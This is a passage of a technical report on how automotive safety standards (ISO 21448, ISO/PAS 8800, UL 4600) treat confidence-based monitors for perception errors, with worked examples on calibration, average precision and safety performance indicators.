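The public text of ISO 21448 supports this separation. In the introduction, ISO explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those in ISO 26262. A developer may therefore reuse the definition of coverage but has to measure the value again, on missed pedestrians and in the conditions of the ODD.

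*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that its monitor, FAME, detected 93.5% of the critical safety violations that were otherwise silent in an autonomous vehicle's perception system. The paper presents FAME as a "verifiable safety mechanism" under ISO 26262 and as a contribution to the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 on operational monitoring. That classification may well be right, but the 93.5% applies only to that system and those tests, so another developer would have to measure the detection rate on their own system.

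### Annex D.2 and the limits of one environment

ISO 21448 treats machine learning mainly in Annex D.2, which the 2021 draft titles "Implications for machine learning". All of Annex D is informative in the final edition, so it only gives developers guidance. The bibliography lists two papers on estimating the uncertainty of neural networks, one by Kendall and Gal and one by Phan and colleagues, but listing them does not require developers to use such estimates.

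Annex C, also informative, is more directly relevant to alarm thresholds. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, the annex's example of a statistical argument, in C.6.3.2, assumes a single environment and does not address what holds in others. Yet developers have to evaluate the vehicle's response to every triggering condition they have identified.

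### Uncertainty as a tool for analysis

Researchers have also used uncertainty estimates to support the analysis ISO 21448 calls for. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, examine a vehicle driving at 60 km/h on a country road and preparing to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches through rain and patches of fog. They list eleven sources of uncertainty, among them fog density, wet road and the quality of the training data, and four possible outcomes: the detector finds the cyclist, finds the truck, misses an object or reports one that isn't there.

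Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst assign evidence to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Suppose the analyst assigns 0.5 to "finds the cyclist", 0.2 to "misses an object" and 0.3 to "one or the other". The belief in a miss is 0.2, because only that share points specifically to a miss. The plausibility of a miss is 0.5, because the undivided 0.3 is also consistent with one. The interval between belief and plausibility shows how much the analyst doesn't know. When two sources contradict each other, Patel and Jung use a rule that moves the conflicting share to "any outcome", which widens the interval.

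In the simulation data, heavier rain was associated with more false boxes, and stronger scattering of the laser light with more missed objects. These results could help engineers decide which triggering conditions to test first. However, they are offline estimates for a type of scenario, and a vehicle could not use them to tell whether it has just missed a particular cyclist. The analysis can include missed objects only because the analysts listed them as a possible outcome.

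In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), Patel and Jung use recorded data to test whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition still meets its target in another. The detector combines four separately trained networks and keeps a box only if at least three of them agree on it. One uncertainty measure grows as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the other as their average confidence falls. Patel and Jung choose a threshold on, for example, clear-weather data, apply it unchanged in rain and compute a confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes among those accepted. If the interval lies entirely below the limit, the target is "applicable" in rain. If it lies entirely above, the target is "not applicable". Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

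When every frame counted as an independent case, 168 of 240 results were decisive. But successive frames show the same cars from almost the same place. When each whole recording counted as one case instead, only 5 results were decisive, all "applicable" and at a loose limit of 10% wrong boxes. The frame-based results are still useful as warnings. On the KITTI dataset, 34% of all boxes at near distance were wrong before any threshold was applied, against 76% at far distance, and thresholds chosen for near objects often failed for far ones.

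A threshold chosen for a detector trained on nuScenes let through about 8% of the wrong boxes on that dataset. On KITTI, with a detector trained on KITTI, the same threshold let through about 25%, because the uncertainty values were lower. This happened even though the measure separated right from wrong boxes better than on nuScenes. The sensor and location changed along with the detector, so retraining may not explain the whole shift, but a developer who retrains a network has good reason to choose and test the threshold again.

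For a condition in which the target is not met, Patel and Jung propose responses that match clause 8 well. The supplier can choose a separate threshold for that condition if the vehicle can recognise it while driving. The manufacturer can remove the condition from the ODD, restrict the function or add a measure elsewhere, such as in sensor fusion. A separate threshold for rain requires a rain sensor, so that sensor's errors must also be counted.

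### What binds a developer in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO can publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) with less consensus than a full International Standard needs. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk, so the document focuses on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument". That makes a universal pass mark for calibration very unlikely, and none appears in the public parts.

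Clause 5 sets out the requirements for conformity, and most later clauses have a subclause called "General requirements". All eight annexes are informative. The best public guide to the binding requirements is a worked example that BSI, the British standards body, published a month after the document came out. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the sentences that contain "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO documents. Four of them bear on a monitor:

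- Developers have to define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI component's errors.
- They have to support the effectiveness of their chosen measures with an argument.
- They have to write safety requirements for the measures that keep the AI safe during operation.
- If the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, they have to report this to the team developing the larger system.

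None of the requirements he restates obliges a developer to estimate uncertainty, but a developer who relies on a monitor must argue that it works. Reporting a limit of the AI system also counts towards conformity. If tests show that the detector, even with its monitor, meets its requirements by day but not at night, the developer must tell the people who design the vehicle's response.

### Managing uncertainty

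Clause 9.5.2 has the title "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". "Uncertainty" can mean much more than what calibrated confidence scores express, though a developer might read the title as a call for such scores. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by Burton and Herd, takes its terms from ISO 21448 and locates uncertainty in the environment, the observations and the technical system. For the pedestrian in fog, these would be how people behave on unlit roads, what the camera loses in the fog and how the network processes what remains. Burton and Herd are mainly concerned with "assurance uncertainty", the doubt about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid.

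A detector's score covers at most part of this. It can't show that the specification forgot people pushing bicycles, or that the test recordings came from a single city. The text of 9.5.2 isn't public, and Hawkins doesn't restate any requirement from clause 9 about scores. The subclause probably helps developers turn gaps in knowledge into requirements, which could include a limit on a detector's uncertainty.

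Clause 8.6, "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", addresses a related difficulty. Its text isn't public either, but Burton and Herd described the problem before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. An assurance argument mixes measured quantities with reasoning, so it is often unclear what level of residual risk has been argued for, and the answer depends on expert judgement. They also cite an economist's condition that probability is measurable only if one knows the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. A monitor's coverage meets this condition reasonably well for the test set on which it was measured. To apply the coverage figure to the open road, a developer needs a reasoned case that the test set resembles open-road conditions, and measuring coverage more precisely can't replace that case.

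*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the sharper criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are supposed to provide that breakdown, but the paper argues that they don't for level 3 systems. The criticism matters for monitors, as the invented example of 100 misses shows. The target of 99 prevented collisions came from assumed figures for the number of encounters and the detector's miss rate, so a developer who can't justify those two figures can't justify the monitor's target.

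### Design measures, runtime measures and learned monitors

Clause 10 covers architectural and development measures, and 14.6.2, titled "Technical safety measures", is in the clause on operation. A monitor plausibly falls under both, since developers design it before release and it operates afterwards. These titles and Hawkins's account of clause 10 support calling a monitor a safety measure, but they include no figure for how much risk it removes.

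The monitor may itself be an AI component. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 covers both AI that provides a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A second network trained to predict the detector's mistakes is clearly a safety mechanism. It needs its own safety requirements, training data and tests, and its developers have to look for functional insufficiencies in it as they would in the detector.

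ISO's AI guidance can apply even to a monitor that only compares the detector's own score with a fixed threshold, because it depends on whether developers allocate safety requirements to the AI technology. The comparison is ordinary software and the least doubtful part of the monitor. But if the safety case relies on the score falling below a threshold of 0.5 whenever a box is wrong, it places a safety requirement on the network that computes the score.

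### Calibration in an informative annex

The clearest reference to calibration is in Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's August 2024 draft includes subclause G.4.4, "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models". The final edition came out only four months later, in December, and probably keeps the subclause, but its contents list gives only the titles of the annexes. Annex G has the same title there and is still informative, so a developer can conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without following G.4.4, and following it doesn't establish conformity.

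The draft lists G.4.4 under "Training safety measures", next to the tuning of training settings and data augmentation, and covers monitoring under a separate heading, G.5. It therefore groups calibration with what developers do to a model before release, whereas Aravantinos and Schlicht class uncertainty estimation as a mechanism for handling failures in operation. The two views are compatible, because developers calibrate a score in advance and a monitor uses it on the road. But developers who cite G.4.4 for the calibration still have to argue separately for the monitor's performance.

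### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins takes a detector for road signs through the steps of ISO/PAS 8800. The example is a simplified, single pass and leaves out some of the document's requirements. It starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From that, from the frame rate and from braking distances, he derives requirements for the detector:

- SR1: it must correctly detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
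- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The risk that SR1 allows depends on how errors cluster. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames per second. For 100 signs that is 5,800 frames, of which the detector may miss 290. If the misses were spread evenly, it would miss about three frames of every sign, which would hardly matter. But it would also meet SR1 if it found 95 signs in every frame and never detected the other five. At that rate, a vehicle that met 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles would drive through ten of them. Hawkins starts from the chance of missing a single sign altogether, but his requirement doesn't limit that chance unless misses are spread out. A confidence monitor wouldn't help with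 a sign that never gets a box.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single one for the machine-learning component, which must achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A second requirement extends this to ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and to obscured or damaged signs. The training images come from German roads, so the developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain, and they add synthetic rain because heavy rain is rare in the data. In the tests, the chosen YOLO model stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the scale used. He notes that such findings may lead developers to renegotiate the requirements, for instance by requiring the system to work only up to a certain level of fog. The vehicle would then need some way to recognise thicker fog.

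### Average precision ignores the size of the scores

To compute average precision, testers sort the boxes by score, then record precision and recall after each box in order. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, an invented test might have four real signs and five boxes.

| Score | Half the score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
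| 0.95 | 0.475 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.450 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.400 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.300 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.150 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall rises by 0.25 at each correct box, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. The fourth sign has no box and adds nothing. Halving every score leaves the order of the boxes unchanged, so the average precision stays at 0.69. But the mean score drops from 0.71 to 0.355, while the share of correct boxes stays at 0.60. Average precision therefore doesn't distinguish the first set of scores, which is somewhat too high on average, from the second, which is far too low.

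The same holds for any change that keeps the order, provided no fixed threshold removes boxes before the test. Mean average precision averages the result over classes, so a developer could apply a different order-preserving change to each class's scores without affecting the mean. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that meets the requirement of 0.90 may therefore have well-calibrated scores or useless ones.

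An average precision of 0.90 also doesn't guarantee SR1. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and reports no false boxes has an average precision of 0.90, because precision stays at 1 until recall stops at 0.90. It meets the machine-learning requirement but misses the 95% in SR1 if both use the same frames. Hawkins asks developers to justify that their minimum average precision satisfies all three original requirements. Here, they would need a higher minimum or, more simply, a separate requirement on recall at the threshold the vehicle will use.

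### What "with a probability > 99%" could mean

SR2 can be read in more than one way. Most likely, it means that the detector must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames that don't contain one. It may report a false detection in almost 1% of these frames, or up to 360 times an hour at ten frames per second. That can be tolerable if the vehicle brakes only after the detector reports a sign in several frames, and if false detections don't persist. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may fool the detector in frame after frame.

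Taken literally, the sentence could also mean that the probability of detecting a sign that isn't there must not exceed 99%. Hawkins can't have intended this, because a detector that reported stop signs in 98 of every 100 empty frames would pass.

On another reading, the 99% is the detector's confidence score, and the detector must never report a false sign with a score above 0.99. This is the only reading that involves uncertainty, but it would pass the wrong detector. If a perfectly calibrated detector reports 10,000 boxes with a score of 0.995, about 50 of them will be false, and it fails. Another developer could multiply all scores by 0.98, so that none exceeds 0.98, and pass without removing a single false sign or changing the average precision. An assessor who finds a sentence like SR2 in a safety case should ask which frames the developers counted and whether the percentage is a frequency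 or a score.

If the 99% is a frequency, as seems likely, none of Hawkins's requirements (three on safety, two on the machine-learning component and five on data) concerns uncertainty. The closest thing to a monitor is a check that runs before the detector. It could reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and so put the vehicle into a safe state. The check assesses only the image and does not use the detector's confidence.

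The omission shows that someone who knows ISO/PAS 8800 well can build an assurance argument for an object detector without mentioning calibration. The document may still cover the subject, since the example draws on only part of it. A developer who wants credit for a monitor would have to add a requirement, perhaps that the monitor raise an alarm for a stated share of the signs missed in ten successive frames, with no more than a stated number of false alarms per 1,000 miles.

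### ISO/TS 5083 and the coming revisions

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to other documents, including ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as extending ISO 26262's principles to vehicles that no longer rely on the driver as the fallback. The analysis of a monitor therefore shifts from warning a person to what the vehicle does by itself. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies the AI guidance to automated driving. Neither description of ISO/TS 5083 mentions a target for calibration or for a monitor's coverage.

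ISO is revising both main documents. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and a planned series of full International Standards entered its work programme on 7 October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. *Part 2* will cover general requirements, and any binding rule on uncertainty would most naturally go there. ISO began studying a working draft of ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026, and the draft has the same scope as the 2022 text. According to ISO's project page, the new edition will replace the 2022 edition. Until then, a safety case should name the editions it relies on, ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024.

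### Claims a developer might make

| Claim about the monitor | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm may start a fallback when the detector is struggling | Supported | Definition of fallback in ISO 21448's own text; titles of 8.3.3 and 8.3.4 |
| Stored alarms help to find unknown triggering conditions | Supported as a method | Field monitoring in ISO 21448's introduction; title of clause 13.3 |
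| A learned monitor falls within ISO/PAS 8800 | Supported | Introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The monitor catches a given share of dangerous errors | Left to the developer's argument | Requirement to argue that measures are effective, as Hawkins restates it |
| The scores are calibrated well enough for their purpose | Left to the developer's argument | G.4.4 in the August 2024 draft, in an informative annex |
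| A threshold chosen in clear weather also works in rain | Left to the developer, who has to test it in rain | *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, on C.6.3.2 of ISO 21448 |
| With the monitor, the vehicle's residual risk is acceptable | Left to the developer's argument | Definitions of acceptance criterion and validation target in ISO 21448 |
| Calibrated scores make the detector conform to ISO/PAS 8800 | Not supported | All annexes are informative; conformity depends on the requirements in the main clauses |
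| A hardware coverage figure applies to missed pedestrians | Not supported | ISO 21448's introduction, on the separate role of ISO 26262 |
| A mean average precision of 0.90 shows that the scores are reliable | Not supported | Average precision depends only on the order of the scores |
| Few alarms on the road mean few unknown hazards | Not supported | Confident errors and never-proposed objects may raise no alarm |

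## What UL 4600 lets a monitor claim

The ISO documents leave the developer to argue for most claims about a monitor. UL 4600 is a standard for writing and assessing such arguments for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its publisher is UL Standards & Engagement (UL in what follows), an American non-profit. A related for-profit company, also known as UL, assesses products against standards but did not issue this one. Anyone who registers can read UL 4600 online for free, so its wording is easier to check than that of the ISO documents.

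### Topics to address, with no pass mark

According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable levels of risk and no obligation to use a particular technology. It requires developers to write a claim-based safety case that addresses prescribed topics. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The standard therefore doesn't specify how many missed pedestrians a monitor has to catch.

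The topics take the form of prompt elements, which are entries under each numbered clause that spell out what the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. The first four names run from strict to loose, and a pitfall is presumably a known mistake to avoid. Developers have to consider all prompt elements, whatever their grade, and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them, according to the public scope text of the current edition (UL, 2023). The lists are not exhaustive, so developers also have to add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

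Developers may exclude a condition from the ODD, but they then have to argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a safety case that excludes snow still has to cover unforecast snow, perhaps by arguing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this will happen very rarely where the vehicle operates. The same reasoning applies to fog on unlit roads. If developers rely on an uncertainty monitor to recognise fog that forms during a trip, the safety case needs evidence that the monitor does so and that the resulting stops are rare enough.

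UL 4600 gives less support to a monitor that asks a person to take over, because its scope text leaves out any credit for a human driver or supervisor. If developers specify ten seconds' warning, the standard covers whether the vehicle gives the full ten seconds, but not whether that is enough time for the person to take over safely.

### What the assessor judges

The best public account of the assessor's role is *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor to the standard. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the company developing the system. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether every claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The page dates from September 2021, and UL revised the assessment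 requirements in 2022, so the details may have changed.

An audit of traceability can catch some bad arguments about monitors. Suppose a developer claims that the monitor flags 90% of missed pedestrians and cites a calibration report as evidence. An assessor who checks the report will find no count of missed pedestrians. But if the developer cites a proper count from recordings that hardly resemble foggy nights, the claim is still traceable to a count, and it takes expertise in perception to see the problem. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, finding such problems is mainly the job of the developer's own experts, who may have chosen the recordings.

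The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. An outsider who learns that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore doesn't learn how many errors its monitor catches. The assessor also doesn't decide how much risk society should accept, a question UL places outside the standard's scope.

### Editions

The third and current edition, published in March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The web store of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists this edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. The contributor who wrote the *Frequently Asked Questions* expected updates every year or two, but there is no public sign of a fourth edition or an open revision.

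The age of an account of UL 4600 matters most for perception. UL (2019) released the December 2019 voting version for personal use, and nearly all of it is identical to the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), changed the requirements on sensors and object tracking in section 8, which also contains the clauses on perception (8.4) and machine learning (8.5). A developer who works from the free voting version should check those clauses against the current text.

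### Perception and machine learning: clauses 8.4 and 8.5

The most detailed published account of the two clauses comes from railway research. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska (2022) use the first edition of UL 4600 to assess an imagined controller for driverless trains. They apply clause 8.4 to all perception software and add clause 8.5 where the software uses machine learning. The discussion below follows their reading of the clauses and uses their railway examples.

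Developers have to justify their test criteria for missed objects. Haxthausen and colleagues consider the rates of missed and false obstacles insufficient on their own, because choosing how hard to brake also requires an accurate distance. They also require errors to be spread evenly over the types of object. A system that watches people boarding a train would be unacceptable if it did very well overall but failed systematically for people in wheelchairs. An average can hide such a failure, since missing all 50 wheelchair users in a test of 10,000 people lowers recall by only half a percentage point.

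They therefore want test data that cover the ODD and contain all types of object equally often. Such data are good for finding weaknesses, but a monitor's coverage on them is an average that gives each type equal weight, so developers have to reweight it before they can use it as a rate for the road.

Clause 8.4 also requires developers to test that the perception software still works acceptably when it encounters objects outside its ontology, the list of object types and relations it can report. A piece of furniture on a platform is one example. A short list of types makes this easier. Obstacle detection on a train needs little more than "obstacle on my track" and "obstacle on another track", so it can report a sofa without identifying it. A road detector whose only classes are "person", "car" and "truck" may have no suitable class for the sofa and may treat it as background.

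Section 8.5 adds robustness and training-data requirements for trained networks. The training data must be separate from the test data, cover the ontology and include rare events with severe consequences. The network must also work well on images outside both sets. A correct answer counts as a pass only if the network reached it for the right reason. For instance, it should recognise a child by size and face, not by the doll the child is carrying. If the monitor is itself a trained network, the same tests would presumably apply to it. An alarm on a foggy road should then come from the fog, not from a type of street lamp that appeared in all the foggy training images.

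Haxthausen and colleagues derive no test of a detector's confidence scores from either clause. The clauses may still address such scores, since the sample evaluation covers only the steps the authors considered crucial. But as in Hawkins's stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800, experts worked through an evaluation of trained perception without needing calibrated scores.

### Two channels on a train

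In the design that Haxthausen and colleagues evaluated, obstacle detection has two channels with separate sensors. One channel interprets its data with conventional image processing and the other with a trained network. A voting function compares the results. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the function passes on the shorter distance. If one channel reports an obstacle and the other a clear track for a longer period, the function signals a failure and the train makes an emergency stop.

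Disagreement between the channels thus serves as an uncertainty monitor. If the network confidently misses a person on the track, its score does not reveal the error, but the other channel may still detect the person.

The design does use a confidence value, between 0 and 1, for the train's position. The controller allows normal operation only while this value is above a minimum, and otherwise switches to a degraded mode in which the train can run more slowly. If a source of position data has no estimate, it reports a confidence of 0, so the controller can detect the gap. Obstacle detection sends the controller only whether there is an obstacle, how far away it is and whether the detection has a fault. If it misses an obstacle, there is no detection to assign a confidence value to.

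Haxthausen and colleagues concluded that driverless freight trains, metro trains and trams of this design could be certified under UL 4600. They excluded high-speed trains because they found evidence of reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. They judged a train that relied exclusively on trained perception "currently not certifiable", and inadvisable on safety grounds. This is their judgement rather than a rule in UL 4600, which is neutral about technology. One of their reasons is that railways have far fewer training images than the car industry, which makes estimates of error rates less trustworthy. That reason is weaker for cars, but their other reason, that a trained network should never be a single point of failure, applies equally to cars.

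The evaluation was a thought experiment and did not include a calculation of residual risk. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) provided one in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They also relaxed the earlier position by allowing two differently trained networks in place of one network and one conventional channel, provided a statistical test shows that the two networks are independent.

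Since UL 4600 contains no limit on risk, they took one from railway research: at most 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its view, twice a day. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and the hazard rate is

0.0016 × 2/24 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

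Gleirscher and colleagues give a lower figure of 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match their own inputs, but both are hundreds of times too high. They therefore combine three such two-channel modules and let the train continue only if all three report a clear track. The rate falls to

0.0016³ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

well within the limit. The result depends almost entirely on independence: if just one in 1,300 of the obstacles that one module misses also escaped the other two, the rate would exceed the limit.

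Gleirscher and colleagues still think that a trained network without a second channel cannot meet the target. They need UL 4600 for their argument because the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. In their reading, UL 4600 lets developers include a trained network's remaining errors in the failure model. A monitor's developer could do the same, but would also have to find and defend a risk limit.

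### Safety performance indicators

Evidence collected before release can go out of date, so UL 4600 also requires developers to check in operation whether their claims still hold, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). The standard, as quoted by Ratiu and colleagues, defines an SPI as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why and respond. Responses can range from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet.

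Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even while its SPI remains within the threshold. They also distinguish lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading ones, which reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Under a note in section 16 of UL 4600, developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone.

Here are two invented SPIs for an uncertainty monitor.

| | Unflagged errors | Stops caused by alarms |
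|---|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor flags at least 90% of dangerous misses in time for the vehicle to react | Alarms stop the vehicle in its lane so rarely that the added risk is acceptable |
| Metric | Of the dangerous misses found afterwards, the number without a timely alarm | Stops in lane after an alarm, per 1,000 km |
| Threshold | Fewer than 11 in a sample of 60 | Fewer than 2 |

For the first SPI, engineers need to find misses without the monitor's help. They can look for pedestrians who were visible at 60 metres but received their first box at 20, and check whether the monitor raised an alarm in between. They have to draw the recordings at random, not from the monitor's stored alarms. Pedestrians who never received a box are harder to find, and engineers need another source of evidence for them.

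The threshold of 11 allows for chance. If the monitor fails to flag exactly 10% of independent misses, a sample of 60 will contain 11 or more unflagged ones only about 3% of the time, so an SPI violation is strong evidence against the claim. But if the monitor fails to flag 15%, the claim is false and the SPI is violated only about 28% of the time. Larger samples make a false claim easier to detect, but they require finding and checking more misses.

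The second SPI is a leading indicator, because engineers can count stops long before another driver hits a stopped vehicle. It also discourages developers from meeting the first SPI by setting the alarm threshold so low that the vehicle stops constantly. A sudden fall in stops also deserves attention, particularly after an update, because a new detector may produce lower uncertainty values, as in Patel and Jung's tests. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 requires developers to consider, with each software update, whether the SPIs need updating.

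### Deriving indicators from doubts

A safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and developers can't attach an SPI to every one. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose which claims should have one, using Dempster-Shafer theory, as Patel and Jung did.

Experts first give each of the lowest claims two numbers between 0 and 1. The decision d is 0 if they reject the claim and 1 if they accept it. The confidence c expresses how much information they have. These give

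belief = d − (1 − c)/2,
disbelief = (1 + c)/2 − d,
uncertainty = 1 − c.

The case study covers a function that steers a vehicle through roadworks. One claim is that the vehicle detects each object early enough to avoid hitting it. The experts were undecided (d = 0.5) and had moderate information (c = 0.6), so belief and disbelief are both 0.3 and uncertainty is 0.4.

The second step combines these values from the subclaims up to the top claim. Where a claim needs all of its subclaims, the method multiplies their beliefs, so belief shrinks quickly. The belief in the top claim, that the vehicle passes through roadworks without a collision or leaving the road, was only 0.017. That figure is weak evidence about the vehicle because it is the product of five rough opinions. The values for single claims are more useful because they show where the experts lack information.

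In the third step, developers list reasons to doubt each claim whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, here 0.2. They try to remove each doubt with new evidence or a better argument. If only data from the road could resolve a doubt, they define an SPI in the fourth step. For the claim about early detection, the SPI is the rate at which first detections come too late, measured by the time left before a collision. An object that the vehicle never detects has no first detection, so this SPI would not count it.

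For the monitor's claim of 90%, the method might start with experts who lean towards acceptance (d = 0.75) but have little data from foggy nights (c = 0.5). This gives a belief of 0.5, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which is well above the limit. One obvious doubt is that the detector may report high confidence that the road is empty when somebody is on it. Tests can reduce this doubt but probably can't remove it for rare conditions, so there is good reason to count unflagged errors on the road.

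Laxman and colleagues leave their SPI thresholds as placeholders and have no fleet data, so their method helps developers decide what to measure but not yet what value to tolerate. A possible next step is to revise confidence in the argument while vehicles are driving, which is the subject of *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

### What a developer may claim and an assessor can demand

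Under UL 4600, a developer may claim that a monitor flags 90% of dangerous misses on certain roads, and may choose both the figure and the technology. The scores don't have to be calibrated unless the argument relies on their numerical values. In return, the assessor can demand:

- a trace from the claim to a count of flagged and unflagged misses, in keeping with the audit that the *Frequently Asked Questions* describes;
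- reasons why the test data cover the ODD and why the test criteria are sufficient, which Haxthausen and colleagues derive from 8.4;
- evidence about training data and robustness if the monitor is a trained network, following their account of 8.5;
- an argument about what happens when the vehicle meets a condition outside the ODD, as UL's scope text requires;
- at least one SPI that could show the claim to be false, with a process for collecting and acting on violations, as Ratiu and colleagues describe section 16.

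The assessor can also ask why 90% is enough, but UL 4600 gives no figure to compare it with. So a developer whose safety case conforms still may not claim that UL has approved 90% as a level of performance.

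## What a calibration result proves when conditions change

The argument for an alarm assumes that confidence scores which match error rates in testing also match them on the road. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues give the usual reason to doubt this: developers calibrate a network to one dataset, and the calibration stops holding for inputs too unlike it. How wrong the scores can then become depends on what the calibration test established.

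### What one test establishes

A calibration result is an average over the mix of places, weather, times of day and objects in the test recordings. It also depends on the rule used to match predicted boxes to real objects and on the score threshold.

The choice of matching rule can greatly change the measured calibration error. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured the error of one camera-based detector in two ways. It was 8.6% under a rule that counts a box as either correct or wrong, depending on how far its centre lies from the real object's. It was 27.2% when they gave each box partial credit, falling from 1 for a perfectly placed box to 0 for one 2 metres off. The detector's scores were a fair guide to whether an object was present but a poor guide to its position.

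The score threshold determines which boxes enter the average. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites Kuzucu and colleagues' criticism that the usual calibration measure for detectors is sensitive to the threshold chosen. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results over 12 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.60. Averaging makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a vehicle runs at one threshold, where the calibration error may be higher or lower than the average.

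A complete statement of a calibration result would be something like, "Among boxes from recordings like these, with a score of at least 0.3 and matched within 2 metres, those scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time." If any of these conditions changes, new evidence is needed for the 90% figure.

### How an average hides fog

Suppose a test produces 10,000 boxes with a score of 0.9. Of these, 9,500 come from clear weather and 500 from fog.

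| | Boxes in the test | Correct | Share correct | Boxes if fog supplies half | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,500 | 8,740 | 92% | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| Fog | 500 | 260 | 52% | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 7,200 |

The pooled rate is exactly 90%, so this score bin adds nothing to the calibration error. In fog, however, nearly half of the boxes are wrong, almost five times as many as the score implies. If half of the boxes in use come from fog, the overall rate drops to 72%, even though the detector works as well in each kind of weather as it did in the test.

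In general, the accuracy in use is

sum over conditions of (share of boxes from the condition) × (accuracy in the condition).

A pooled calibration figure weights each condition by its share of the test recordings, and those shares change on the road. A developer who reports only the pooled figure leaves out the figure for fog, which is the one needed on a foggy road.

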